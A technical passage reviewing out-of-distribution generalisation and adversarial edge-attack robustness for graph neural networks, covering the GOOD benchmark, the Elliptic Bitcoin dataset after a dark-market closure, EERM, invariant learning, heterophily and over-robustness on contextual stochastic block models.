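*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds separate covariate and concept shifts from the same datasets. An earlier benchmark, GDS, did not separate the two kinds of shift. GOOD has 11 datasets, each paired with one or more properties to shift, for 17 combinations. Each combination has three splits, one with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift, for a total of 51.

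A covariate split sorts the data by a property that should not determine the label, then gives the training and test sets different values of that property. In the synthetic dataset Motif, for example, each graph joins a small motif, which determines the label, to a larger base graph, which does not. *GOOD*'s training graphs for Motif have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, and its test graphs have paths (*Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift*, 2024). In the version that shifts size, training graphs have 6 to 45 nodes and test graphs have 68 to 155.

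In a concept split, the property takes the same values throughout, but its correlation with the label changes. In a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, for example, each colour mostly accompanies one digit in training but is unrelated to the digit in the test set. A model that has learned to predict the digit from its colour will fail. The properties of real molecules cannot be reassigned like colours, so Gui and colleagues select molecules at rates that produce the correlation they want.

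This is a narrower kind of concept shift than a change in what counts as fraud. Gui and colleagues assume that some part of the input fully determines the label and still does after the shift. They wanted shifts that a model could in principle handle, and invariant learning needs that assumption.

Even so, scores fell on every dataset under ordinary training. The table gives the in-distribution score followed by the score after the shift. HIV and Twitch use ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 50% on this measure. The other scores are accuracies.

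| Dataset and shifted property | Covariate shift, % | Concept shift, % |
|---|---|---|
| Arxiv, publication year | 72.7 → 71.1 | 74.8 → 67.3 |
| Arxiv, degree | 77.5 → 58.9 | 75.3 → 63.0 |
| Cora, degree | 72.3 → 56.3 | 68.7 → 60.5 |
| Twitch, language | 70.7 → 49.0 | 80.3 → 57.3 |
| WebKB, university | 38.3 → 14.3 | 65.0 → 27.8 |
| HIV, molecular scaffold | 82.8 → 69.6 | 84.2 → 72.3 |
| HIV, molecule size | 83.7 → 59.9 | 88.1 → 63.3 |

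On Twitch, the model did about as well as random guessing when tested on a new language. On WebKB, where the task is to sort university web pages into five classes, the model scored below the 20% expected from random guessing when tested on a new university.

The two Arxiv rows use the same papers, but scores fell by 1.6 points under the covariate split by year and by 18.6 under the one by degree. Part of the larger drop is probably due to harder test nodes. A model trained and tested on a random split scored 73.0%, so the 77.5% for the degree split suggests that papers at the training end of the degree ranking were easier than average. Some of the test papers might have been hard to classify even for a model trained on similar ones.

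The scores after the shift are also somewhat inflated, because Gui and colleagues used labelled data from a shifted distribution to decide which version of each model to keep. Someone deploying a model for next year would not yet have such labels. On the concept split of HIV by size, choosing with in-distribution data would have lowered the score from 63.3% to 44.8%.

Gui and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine methods designed to handle distribution shift, and most made little difference. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training environment, was best on 8 of 34 splits. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, was best on 7. A method could help with one type of shift and hurt with the other. On the HIV dataset split by size, DIR, which tries to isolate the part of a graph that causes its label, raised the score from 63.3% to 72.6% under concept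 shift but lowered it from 59.9% to 57.1% under covariate shift.

### Popularity, locality and density

For the structural splits described earlier, Bazhenov and colleagues measure popularity by PageRank, the share of time that a random walker on the graph spends at a node. For locality, the walker keeps returning to one chosen node, so nodes near it score highest. For density, they use the clustering coefficient

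$$c_i = \frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the number of edges among those neighbours. A person whose friends all know each other has a coefficient of 1.

The training data come from the half of the nodes with the highest values, and the shifted test set is the 40% with the lowest. Each split imitates a plausible way of collecting labels. For example, a search company might label popular pages first, and a crawler that follows links from one page will gather only pages near it.

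Across eight datasets, accuracy under ordinary training fell by an average of 4.4% under the popularity split, 5.5% under density and 13.6% under locality. A model's result on one split was a poor predictor of its results on the others. On Citeseer, accuracy changed by only 0.02% under the popularity split but fell by 26.5% under locality. The worst drop was 30.9%, on a network of photography products that Amazon customers bought together.

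The density split is also risky because a model's certainty barely drops on shifted nodes. Bazhenov and colleagues checked whether models were less certain on these nodes than on ordinary ones. Certainty separated the two groups well for locality, with an ROC-AUC of 85.7%, but hardly better than chance for density, at 52.1%. They link the density result to the fact that standard GNNs cannot count triangles, which determine the clustering coefficient.

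Ensembles of several GNNs and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of nodes, did best on the shifted nodes. But Mixup also ranked first on unshifted nodes in all three splits, so part of its advantage was higher accuracy in general. Accuracy on shifted nodes also improved when Bazhenov and colleagues replaced one graph layer with a layer that ignores edges and let each node keep more of its own information. This change helped on five of seven datasets in the popularity and density splits and on three in the locality split.

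They acknowledge that the splits are synthetic and that natural shifts would be better where they exist. The splits also leave out outside events that change a network, such as a market closing.

### Elliptic and the closure of a dark market

In fraud data, natural shift is hard to separate from adversarial perturbation because some of the people who generate the data are trying to avoid detection. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Elliptic dataset, which has 203,769 Bitcoin transactions as nodes and 234,355 payment flows as edges. About 2% of the transactions are labeled illicit, 21% are labeled licit, and the rest are unlabeled. The data form 49 snapshots about two weeks apart, with no edges between snapshots. Researchers usually train models on the first 34 snapshots and test them on the last 15.

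Because illicit transactions are rare, researchers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are illicit, and recall is the share of illicit transactions that the model flags.

*EasyDGL* (2023) reports poor results for every model from around snapshot 43, when a dark market (a website that sells illegal goods for Bitcoin) shut down. The F1 score of SpikeNet, a GNN for graphs that change over time, fell from 0.520 in snapshots 40–42 to 0.005 in snapshots 43–46, and was 0.036 in snapshots 47–49. Over the same three periods, its accuracy rose from 83.3% to 85.6% and then 90.2%, which alone would have suggested that the model was improving.

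Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, found that the share of illicit transactions fell from 11.6% to 0.3% after snapshot 42. Maganti interprets this as illicit transactions becoming rarer while their features stayed the same, because the overall distance between the features of each test snapshot and those of the training data stayed nearly constant. But when only 0.3% of transactions are illicit, the features of all of them could change greatly with little effect on that distance.

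Maganti describes the collapse as a fall in recall while precision held up. A change in the frequency of illicit transactions cannot by itself explain this. If these transactions and their surroundings had otherwise stayed the same, a fixed model would still have flagged the same share of them, and only precision would have fallen.

SpikeNet's scores also point to a fall in recall. Let $t$ be the share of all transactions that the model correctly flags as illicit, and $e$ the share that it gets wrong, which is 1 minus accuracy. By the definition of F1,

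$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t+e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{e\,F_1}{2(1-F_1)}.$$

This gives a $t$ of about 9% in snapshots 40–42 and 0.04% in snapshots 43–46. Dividing by Maganti's illicit shares of 11.6% and 0.3% gives a recall of roughly 78% before the closure and 12% after it. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over several runs with rates from another paper, but rounding can't explain a fall this large.

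The remaining illicit transactions, or the transactions around them, therefore seem to have differed from those in the training data. Offenders may have adapted. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that closing a market reduces trade only temporarily, so many users probably move elsewhere. The mix of crimes may also have changed. Elliptic's illicit class includes scams, ransomware and Ponzi schemes, so if the closed market had supplied most of the illicit transactions, the rest would look different even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Labels are another possible cause, because they depend on knowing which entity made a transaction, and trade that moved to an unknown site would no longer be counted as illicit.

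Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart using Elliptic, because no edges connect its snapshots, so they cannot follow an offender from before the closure to after it. Any adaptation that did occur was not limited by a perturbation budget, and offenders were more likely trying to avoid the police than a particular GNN, so the adversarial risk defined earlier does not cover it.

### Features and edges on Elliptic

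Random forests, which combine many decision trees, outperformed GNNs on Elliptic even over the whole test period. Weber and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.788 for a random forest, 0.628 for a GCN, and 0.705 for a GCN that also passes each node's own features directly to the output. In Maganti's experiments seven years later, a random forest scored 0.821 and GraphSAGE 0.689. Maganti presents this as a reversal of earlier findings, but lists Weber and colleagues' random forest at 0.64, well below the best score in their paper.

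The random forest also uses the graph, since 72 of Weber and colleagues' 166 features summarise a transaction's immediate neighbours. Without those 72 features, the forest's F1 fell to 0.694. Fixed summaries of the neighbourhood may have been more robust than learned message passing.

Maganti's claim that real edges harm performance is weaker. Shuffling the edges at random raised GraphSAGE's F1 from 0.290 to 0.380, but the starting model was far worse than the version that scored 0.689, so the result is little evidence about how edges affect a well-trained GNN. Maganti also found that GraphSAGE scored 0.294 when the later snapshots were present during training, and attributes this to exposure to later edges. But no edge joins two snapshots, so message passing cannot carry information from later transactions to the training nodes. Normalisation statistics computed over the whole graph are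 a more likely cause.

### How EERM works

Invariant learning normally requires training data from several environments, but a citation or social network often provides only one. Wu and colleagues designed Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM) to create additional environments by editing the training graph.

They motivate it with a small example, which is easiest to follow without the averaging over neighbours. Suppose a label $y$ depends on a feature $x_1$, while a second feature $x_2$ depends on the label:

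$$y = x_1 + n_1, \qquad x_2 = y + n_2 + \epsilon.$$

The noise terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ have variance 1, and $\epsilon$ is an offset that differs between environments. In a citation network, $x_1$ might describe where a paper appeared and $x_2$ how often others cite it. A model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. When the two weights add up to 1, its expected squared error in an environment with offset $\epsilon$ is

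$$(1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_2^2\epsilon^2.$$

If the offsets have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average error is lowest at $\theta_2 = 1/(2+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, ordinary training gives $x_2$ a weight of one third and reaches an average error of 0.67. A model that uses only $x_1$ has an error of 1, so using $x_2$ lowers the error on the training data. But in a new environment with an offset of 5, the ordinary model's error rises to 3.33, while the error of the model that uses only $x_1$ stays at 1.

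Penalising the variance of the error across environments removes the advantage of using $x_2$. Wu and colleagues state that this variance reaches its minimum only when $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. But if only the offset changes, a model that ignores both features also has zero variance, because its error is the same in every environment. Ruling out such uniformly bad models requires the mean error, which EERM includes.

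EERM uses $K$ generators, each of which edits the edges of the training graph. Training repeats four steps.

1. For every node, each generator draws a set number of possible partners. It adds an edge where there was none and removes one where there was.
2. The GNN classifies the nodes of each edited graph, using the original labels to calculate the losses $L_1, \dots, L_K$.
3. The generators change their edit probabilities to increase the variance of these losses. Because an edge either exists or does not, they use REINFORCE, a method that makes sampled choices more likely when they lead to a higher reward.
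4. After several rounds of the first three steps, the GNN changes its weights to reduce

$$\text{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_K) + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the mean loss.

### EERM's inner search compared with an attack

The generators resemble an attack in that they edit the same edges, may change only a limited number of them, rely on the labels staying correct, and adapt to the current model. Wu and colleagues took the idea of editing edges from research on adversarial robustness.

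An attacker tries to raise the loss, whereas a generator can increase the variance of the losses by making its graph easier. With two generators, losses of 0.2 and 1.0 have a higher variance than losses of 1.1 and 1.2, but an attacker would prefer the second pair because both losses are higher. Training the GNN to equalise the losses can also produce a different model from adversarial training, which concentrates on the highest loss.

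The mean and variance of the loss still limit the worst case among the edited graphs, because the largest of any $K$ numbers cannot exceed their mean by more than $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations. If three edited graphs have a mean loss of 0.5 and a variance of 0.02, none can have a loss above 0.7. But this bound applies only to the graphs that the generators produced. An attacker who searches with gradients after training may find one with a much higher loss.

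Wu and colleagues tested EERM on artificial features, new networks and later periods, but not against a structure attack, so their experiments don't show whether a model trained on these edits would withstand PGD or PR-BCD. A fair test would attack the finished EERM model directly and compare it with an ordinary GNN of similar clean accuracy. Reusing the edits from EERM's own training would be too easy a test and could make the model look more robust than it is, as attacks prepared on another model did for the earlier defences.

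### EERM's results on natural shift

Wu and colleagues reported that EERM improved results on most of their tests, with ROC-AUC on Twitch rising by up to 7.0%. With GPR-GNN, which learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, EERM raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Arxiv papers from 2014–2016 and from 41.5% to 44.9% on papers from 2018–2020. Without in-distribution scores, we cannot tell how much of the gain on the 2018–2020 papers came from greater robustness and how much from higher accuracy overall.

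EERM's largest improvement on Facebook-100 was on the Texas network, where accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.8%, a relative gain of 7.2%. The task has two classes, so the ordinary model performed close to chance and EERM was only slightly better. On the Penn network, neither method exceeded 52%.

Wu and colleagues trained on five of Elliptic's 49 snapshots, validated on five and tested on 33. They left out the first six, which have fewer than ten illicit transactions each, according to *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025). EERM improved F1 by about 10% on average, but its score also dropped after the market closed. Editing edges in early snapshots could not reproduce the patterns of Bitcoin crime that followed the closure.

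Independent comparisons were less favourable to EERM. On the ten GOOD splits for which Gui and colleagues obtained an EERM score, it beat ordinary training on three, tied on one and lost on six. It ran out of memory on Arxiv. In Bazhenov and colleagues' tests, EERM's average rank on shifted nodes was better than that of ordinary training for locality shifts, barely better for popularity shifts and worse for density shifts.

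### Why invariant learning often fails on graphs

*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains part of this gap. It studies VREx, whose variance penalty EERM also uses, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Both can learn to ignore $x_2$ in the small example above, but message passing makes the problem harder.

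On a graph, the label may depend on the features of a node's neighbours, or of their neighbours. Wang and colleagues write this as

$$Y = \tilde A^{\,k} X_1 + n_1,$$

where $\tilde A$ averages over neighbours and $k$ is the number of steps over which features affect the label. The spurious feature $X_2$ depends on the labels of nearby nodes and on the environment. An invariant model must therefore ignore $X_2$ and also aggregate $X_1$ over the right number of steps.

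Suppose that a GNN aggregates over $s$ steps and gives $X_2$ no weight. Apart from the useless solution of ignoring $X_1$ too, IRM's condition then requires the weight on $X_1$ to be

$$\theta_1 = \frac{(\tilde A^k X_1)^\top(\tilde A^s X_1)}{\|\tilde A^s X_1\|^2}.$$

If $s = k$, the weight is 1 in every environment. If $s \ne k$, the right-hand side depends on the graph, so generally no single weight satisfies the condition in every environment. A plain GCN has a fixed number of layers and may be unable to match $k$. A GNN with adjustable aggregation could match it, but the IRM and VREx objectives are not enough to ensure that it does. Wang and colleagues prove that some solutions to both objectives still use the spurious feature.

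The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training will always find them. The experiments fit the theory. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, averaged 57.7% with ordinary training under covariate shift on four GOOD datasets, compared with 57.6% with IRM and 58.5% with VREx.

Wang and colleagues propose a method, CIA, that brings the representations of nodes closer together if the nodes share a class but come from different environments. It scored 59.7%. When they used it in place of the variance penalty in EERM, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 57.3% on Cora split by degree, but only from 29.4% to 29.5% on WebKB. A version that compares only nearby nodes and needs no environment labels averaged 61.9%. Too strong a penalty also erases the differences between classes. In one synthetic test, CIA's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing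 after about 50 passes through the data.

### Heterophily and conditional shift

A model can also fail because a node's neighbours become less informative. *Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift* (Zhu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) studied conditional shift, a change in the relation between a node's representation and its label. Changing the graph's edges can alter that representation even when the node's own features stay the same.

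They analyse random graphs with two equally common classes. The features of each class scatter around $\mu$ or $-\mu$, nodes in the same class link with probability $p$, and nodes in different classes link with probability $q$. One GCN layer moves the class averages to $\pm r\mu$, where

$$r = \frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

When 90% of a node's neighbours share its class, $r$ is 0.8, but when 60% do, $r$ falls to 0.2 and the two averages are much closer together. Averaging over $D$ neighbours also reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt D$, which is why GNNs do so well on homophilous graphs.

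Now suppose that both classes' features move by $\delta\mu$ in the same direction. Relative to the noise, a GCN magnifies this movement by $\sqrt D$. Zhu and colleagues measure conditional shift as the share of nodes whose most likely label, given their representation, has changed:

$$\Delta = \frac{\Phi\big(\sqrt D(r+\delta)\|\mu\|\big)-\Phi\big(\sqrt D(r-\delta)\|\mu\|\big)}{2}.$$

The formula has this form when $r$ is at least $\delta$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model that ignores edges, $\sqrt D$ and $r$ are both replaced by 1. Setting $D = 9$, $\|\mu\| = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$ in these formulas gives the following results.

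| Model | Error before the feature shift | Error after it | Conditional shift $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 15.9% | 16.3% | 4.8% |
| GCN, 90% same-class neighbours | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| GCN, 60% same-class neighbours | 27.4% | 30.8% | 19.2% |

The result in the table depends on homophily, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that GNNs amplify feature shift. When 90% of neighbours share a node's class, the GCN magnifies the feature shift but separates the classes so well that conditional shift is smaller than for the model without edges. At 60%, the separation between classes is too small to offset the same feature shift.

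A change in homophily can raise a model's error even without any feature shift. In this example, a GCN trained on a graph with 90% same-class neighbours has an error of 0.8% at that level of homophily and 27.4% on a graph with 60%. The formula gives $\Delta = 0$ here, although Zhu and colleagues state that a change in homophily alone always worsens conditional shift. The classes overlap more, but the best boundary between them does not move. Conditional shift appears once $q$ exceeds $p$, because the two class averages then swap sides. With only 10% same-class neighbours, a GCN trained on the 90% graph would misclassify 99.2% of nodes. Real GNNs usually retain some of a node's own features, which reduces the effect.

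### Whole-graph methods in 2025

Many invariant methods for classifying whole graphs, such as the well-known CIGA, try to find the subgraph that determines the label and ignore the rest. In a molecule, that subgraph might be the group of atoms responsible for a chemical property. In *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025) compared CIGA with ordinary training and more than a dozen other methods on 11 splits from GOOD and DrugOOD, a benchmark of drug molecules.

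CIGA beat ordinary training on 9 of the 11 splits, but its average gain on the eight molecular splits was only 1.6 points. Its largest gains, 6.9 and 5.2 points, were on the synthetic Motif graphs, and these depend heavily on how well the ordinary model was trained. Shen and colleagues' ordinary GNN scored 60.9% when the base graph changed and 46.6% when the size changed, compared with CIGA's 67.8% and 51.9%. Gui and colleagues had reported 68.7% and 51.7% for ordinary training on the same two splits, about as good as CIGA.

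Shen and colleagues' own method, MPHIL, represents each class by several typical examples and pushes different classes apart. It beat ordinary training on all 11 splits, by an average of 4.7 points on the molecular ones, and had the highest score on nine. They report only scores after the shift, so a higher score could reflect greater robustness or higher accuracy in general. They also did not test attacks on the molecules' structure, so CIGA's gains in this comparison do not show how it would perform against an adversary.

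## Resistance to edge changes that alter the correct label

The attack scores discussed so far assume that the edits leave the correct label unchanged, which is hard to check in a citation network with thousands of nodes. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm et al., 2023) tested this assumption on synthetic graphs, where one can compute a node's most likely class. Edits within common budgets often changed that class, and every GNN tested kept its original prediction for some of the nodes whose class had changed.

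### Contextual stochastic block models

A contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) is a recipe for random graphs whose nodes have features. With two classes it has three steps.

1. Assign each node to class 0 or class 1 with equal probability.
2. Draw its features from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ for class 1 or $-\mu$ for class 0, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction.
3. Link each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they do not.

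Zhu and colleagues used graphs of this type to analyze conditional shift. Anyone who knows how the graphs are generated can compute the probability of each class for a new node, given its features $x$, its edges and the labels of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no other classifier makes fewer errors on average.

If the known nodes are split equally between the classes, the log-odds of class 1 are

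$$S = \frac{2\mu^\top x}{\sigma^2} + (n_1 - n_0)\,w, \qquad w = \ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the node's neighbours in each class. The first term is the evidence from features. In the second, an edge to a class 1 node is $p/q$ times as likely if the new node is also in class 1. Missing edges carry a little information too, which accounts for the factors $1-q$ and $1-p$. The Bayes classifier chooses class 1 when $S$ is positive.

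### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Let $f$ be the model under test and $g$ a reference classifier, here the Bayes classifier, whose predictions are taken as the correct labels. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ assign the same label to a node in the original graph. An edited graph is an adversarial example if the edit changes $f$'s prediction for that node but not $g$'s, and an over-robust example if it changes $g$'s prediction but not $f$'s.

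Take $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.01$, so that each surplus edge towards class 1 adds $w = 1.119$ to the log-odds. A node with three neighbours in class 1, one in class 0 and feature log-odds of 0.5 scores

$$0.5 + 2 \times 1.119 = 2.738.$$

The node's correct label is class 1, with a probability of 94%. Adding two edges to class 0 nodes cancels the surplus of edges to class 1 nodes and leaves a score of 0.5, so the correct label is still class 1. Adding a third lowers the score to $-0.619$, and the correct label becomes class 0.

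A model that switches to class 0 after one added edge is fragile, because the evidence still favours class 1. If it never switches, it is over-robust from the third edge onwards. An MLP ignores edges, so it is over-robust on every such node, even though it scores perfectly against edge attacks.

This calculation counts all class 0 nodes equally, whether or not their features resemble the target's. Gosch and colleagues prove that, when $p$ exceeds $q$, the quickest way to change the correct label is to add edges to the other class or delete edges within the node's own class, in any order.

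Here, the "correct label" is a node's most likely class if the graph is taken at face value. This can differ from the class the node was assigned, because a CSBM assigns classes first and then generates edges based on them, so editing the edges afterwards does not change the assigned class. For example, a fraudster who links to three honest customers is still a fraudster, and a bank that knew the links were fake would be right to ignore them. But if a criminal takes over an honest customer's account, the new links are real evidence that the account has changed. Gosch and colleagues discuss a case like this, in which an adversary takes over a clean account and tries to stay undetected.

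An attack and a natural change can produce the same graph. Suppose the example node has three added edges, and an attack always starts from the original neighbourhood. Class 1 has a probability of 94% if the edges are an attack and 35% if they arose naturally. Keeping class 1 is the better choice only if attacks account for more than about a quarter of such cases. Whether resistance is desirable therefore depends partly on how common attacks are, which cannot be determined from the budget or the graph.

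### A network in which unlike nodes link

Suppose a company moves its model to a network where $p$ and $q$ are swapped, so links mostly join different classes. Three class 1 neighbours are now evidence for class 0, and the untouched node's score is $0.5 - 2.238 = -1.738$.

| Edges added to class 0 | Log-odds in the old network | Correct label | Log-odds in the new network | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
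| 0 | 2.738 | 1 | −1.738 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.619 | 1 | −0.619 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.619 | 0 | 1.619 | 1 |

Resistance to edits concerns how a model responds when a node's edges change, so it does not apply to the first row, where the edges are unchanged. The node has the same features and labelled neighbours as before, but their relation to the label has changed, which makes this a concept shift. The Bayes classifier for the old network has no adversarial or over-robust examples on that network, yet it still gives class 1 a probability of 94%, when the true probability is now 15%. Added edges to class 0 now make class 1 more likely, reversing their earlier effect.

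A milder change does much less harm. If $p$ fell from 0.03 to 0.02 while $q$ stayed at 0.01, each surplus edge would still be evidence for class 1, and the node would score 1.907. *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) proves more generally that a linear classifier trained on features averaged over neighbours carries over to graphs with other values of $p$ and $q$, if the class means stay the same, the graphs are dense enough and $p$ remains clearly above $q$. The best direction for separating the classes runs from one mean to the other, whatever the exact link probabilities. Swapping $p$ and $q$ reverses that direction, and the theorem does not cover this case.

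One remedy is to rely on a pattern that survives the swap. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EvenNet*, use only nodes an even number of steps away, on the principle that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. If a share $h$ of each node's neighbours belongs to its own class, the share among nodes reached in two steps is

$$h^2 + (1-h)^2.$$

The probability that a two-step neighbour shares the node's class is 62.5% both before the swap ($h = 0.75$) and after it ($h = 0.25$). In the new network, the example node's three class 1 neighbours mostly link to class 0 nodes, so the two-step evidence correctly indicates class 0. In the old network, however, the two-step evidence is weaker than the evidence from direct neighbours, 75% of which share the node's class.

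Lei and colleagues also report that EvenNet outperformed existing defences against attacks on the whole graph. They explain both results by homophily, which such attacks lower and which differs between networks. If they are right, robustness to attack and to natural shift can have the same cause, but only when the shift resembles a change in homophily. Edits can still affect a node under this design, because each false neighbour connects it to that neighbour's own neighbours.

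Another remedy is to adapt to the new network. Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Matcha*, study a GNN layer that adds $\gamma$ times the average of the neighbours' features to a node's own. For a node with $d$ neighbours, the best weight is

$$\gamma = d(2h-1).$$

With four neighbours, it is 2 before the swap and −2 after it. *Matcha* adjusts such weights without labels, using the model's own predictions to separate the classes. On CSBM graphs whose homophily fell from 80% to 20%, it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 89.7%. On OGB-Arxiv, with some same-class edges deleted from the test graph, it raised accuracy only from 41.1% to 41.7%. *Matcha* changes the model, whereas *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) keeps a trained GNN fixed and changes the test graph's homophily to reduce the GNN's errors.

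Over-robustness can also do harm without concept shift. For example, a researcher who changes fields starts to cite different work over time. The relation between citations and field stays the same, but the researcher's correct label changes. A model that is insensitive to a few new edges will keep predicting the old label for too long.

### How often permitted edits changed the label

Gosch and colleagues generated training graphs with 1,000 nodes, setting $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$ to match Cora's average numbers of same-class and different-class neighbours. They then tested inductively, adding one new node at a time, 1,000 times per graph, and attacking its edges.

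They varied $K$, the distance between the two class means in units of $\sigma$, and sampled ten training graphs for each value. When $K$ is small, the features reveal little about the class. The table shows how well the Bayes classifier did on unedited graphs, followed by the share of test nodes whose correct label changed when the attack linked them to nodes of the other class.

| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
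|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes accuracy, features only, % | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Bayes accuracy, features and edges, % | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Label changed by 1 edge, % | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| By 2 edges, % | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| By 3 edges, % | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| By as many edges as the node had, % | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
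| By two more than that, % | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

These figures are the share of nodes for which at least one edit within the budget changes the correct label. They are not the share of permitted graphs in which the label changes, since many permitted edits would leave the label unchanged or strengthen the evidence for it.

The log-odds formula explains the pattern. With these values of $p$ and $q$, each surplus edge contributes 1.44 to the log-odds. The features of an average class 1 node contribute $K^2/2$, which is 0.5 at $K=1$ but 12.5 at $K=5$, nearly as much as nine surplus edges.

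Gosch and colleagues later added a per-node limit to whole-graph budgets. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because at $K=1$ a single edge still changes the correct label of one node in eleven.

Requiring an attack to preserve every node's degree does not guarantee that the correct labels stay the same either. An adversary can swap endpoints between an edge within class 0 and an edge within class 1, replacing them with two edges between the classes. Each of the four nodes keeps its degree but loses a neighbour of its own class and gains one of the other.

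### Over-robustness of graph neural networks

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues first count how many edge changes a prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree and average over the test nodes. This gives the conventional robustness $R(f)$. Counting only the changes that leave the correct label intact gives $R(f,g)$. Over-robustness is the remaining share:

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

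If an attacker can make up to four edge changes to the node in the earlier example, a model that never changes its prediction withstands all four. Only the first two leave the correct label unchanged, so half of the model's measured robustness on this node is over-robustness.

They tested six GNN architectures introduced between 2017 and 2022. Their main attack for finding over-robustness links the target node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. These edges count fully against the original label, but they affect a GNN very little because the new neighbours look like the target. The next table gives the results at $K=0.5$ with a budget equal to the node's degree. Each cell gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure for the same model followed by label propagation, explained below.

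| Model | Over-robustness, similar-node attack, % | Over-robustness, Nettack, % | Accuracy on unedited graphs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3 → 20.9 | 11.4 → 3.6 | 71.5 → 86.1 |
| SGC | 29.6 → 18.2 | 4.6 → 1.1 | 73.5 → 87.0 |
| APPNP | 30.1 → 22.0 | 10.1 → 5.6 | 76.7 → 86.3 |
| GAT | 29.2 → 20.5 | 15.1 → 6.8 | 77.6 → 86.7 |
| GATv2 | 29.4 → 20.8 | 12.4 → 6.3 | 76.7 → 86.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 → 21.2 | 17.7 → 7.4 | 70.6 → 86.4 |
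| MLP | 35.6 → 14.8 | 26.4 → 6.9 | 57.2 → 88.8 |

Under the similar-node attack, all six GNNs were nearly as over-robust as the MLP, which has the maximum over-robustness because it does not use edges. Over-robustness fell as features became more informative. For the GCN, it was 25.7% at $K=1$, 14.1% at $K=2$ and 0.4% at $K=5$.

Nettack found less over-robustness because it searches for edges that mislead a GNN quickly, so the prediction often changes before the correct label does. A gradient attack run directly on each model found even less, 7.6% for the GCN at $K=0.5$. Low over-robustness can therefore mean the model is fragile. Under the gradient attack, conventional robustness was a good indicator of robustness measured with correct labels.

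With weak attacks, however, the conventional measure could reverse a ranking. When an attack added random edges to nodes of the other class, label propagation used alone always looked least robust by this measure. When Gosch and colleagues counted only changes that preserved the label, it was the most robust method at $K=0.5$ and below. Weak attacks thus make models that ignore edges look more robust than they are, which is another reason to use the adaptive attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues.

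### Label propagation

Label propagation spreads known labels along edges. Each node starts with a score for each class, then repeatedly mixes its neighbours' scores with its own starting scores. When label propagation follows a GNN, labelled nodes start with their true labels and unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predictions.

This step reduced over-robustness for every model in the table and raised accuracy by about 9 to 32 points. It often also improved resistance to true adversarial examples. Gosch and colleagues report that it does not reduce accuracy, but in their detailed results accuracy sometimes fell slightly where features were already informative. The GCN lost 0.8 points at $K=3$ and 1.3 points at $K=5$.

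Part of the benefit comes from extra information. The Bayes classifier uses the neighbours' labels, but a GNN receives only their features, which at $K=0.5$ distinguish the classes barely better than chance. A model that cannot infer a new neighbour's class is unlikely to respond to it correctly. Label propagation alone reached 89.2% accuracy at $K=0.5$, against 77.6% for the best GNN, so much of the GNNs' over-robustness there probably comes from not using the available labels.

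### Accuracy and robustness for an added node

Researchers have often suggested that a model must give up some accuracy to become robust. Gosch and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary for classifying one node newly added to a labelled graph, provided that robustness means having neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. They consider the objective

$$\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda\big(\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(f,g) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{\text{over}}(f,g)\big),$$

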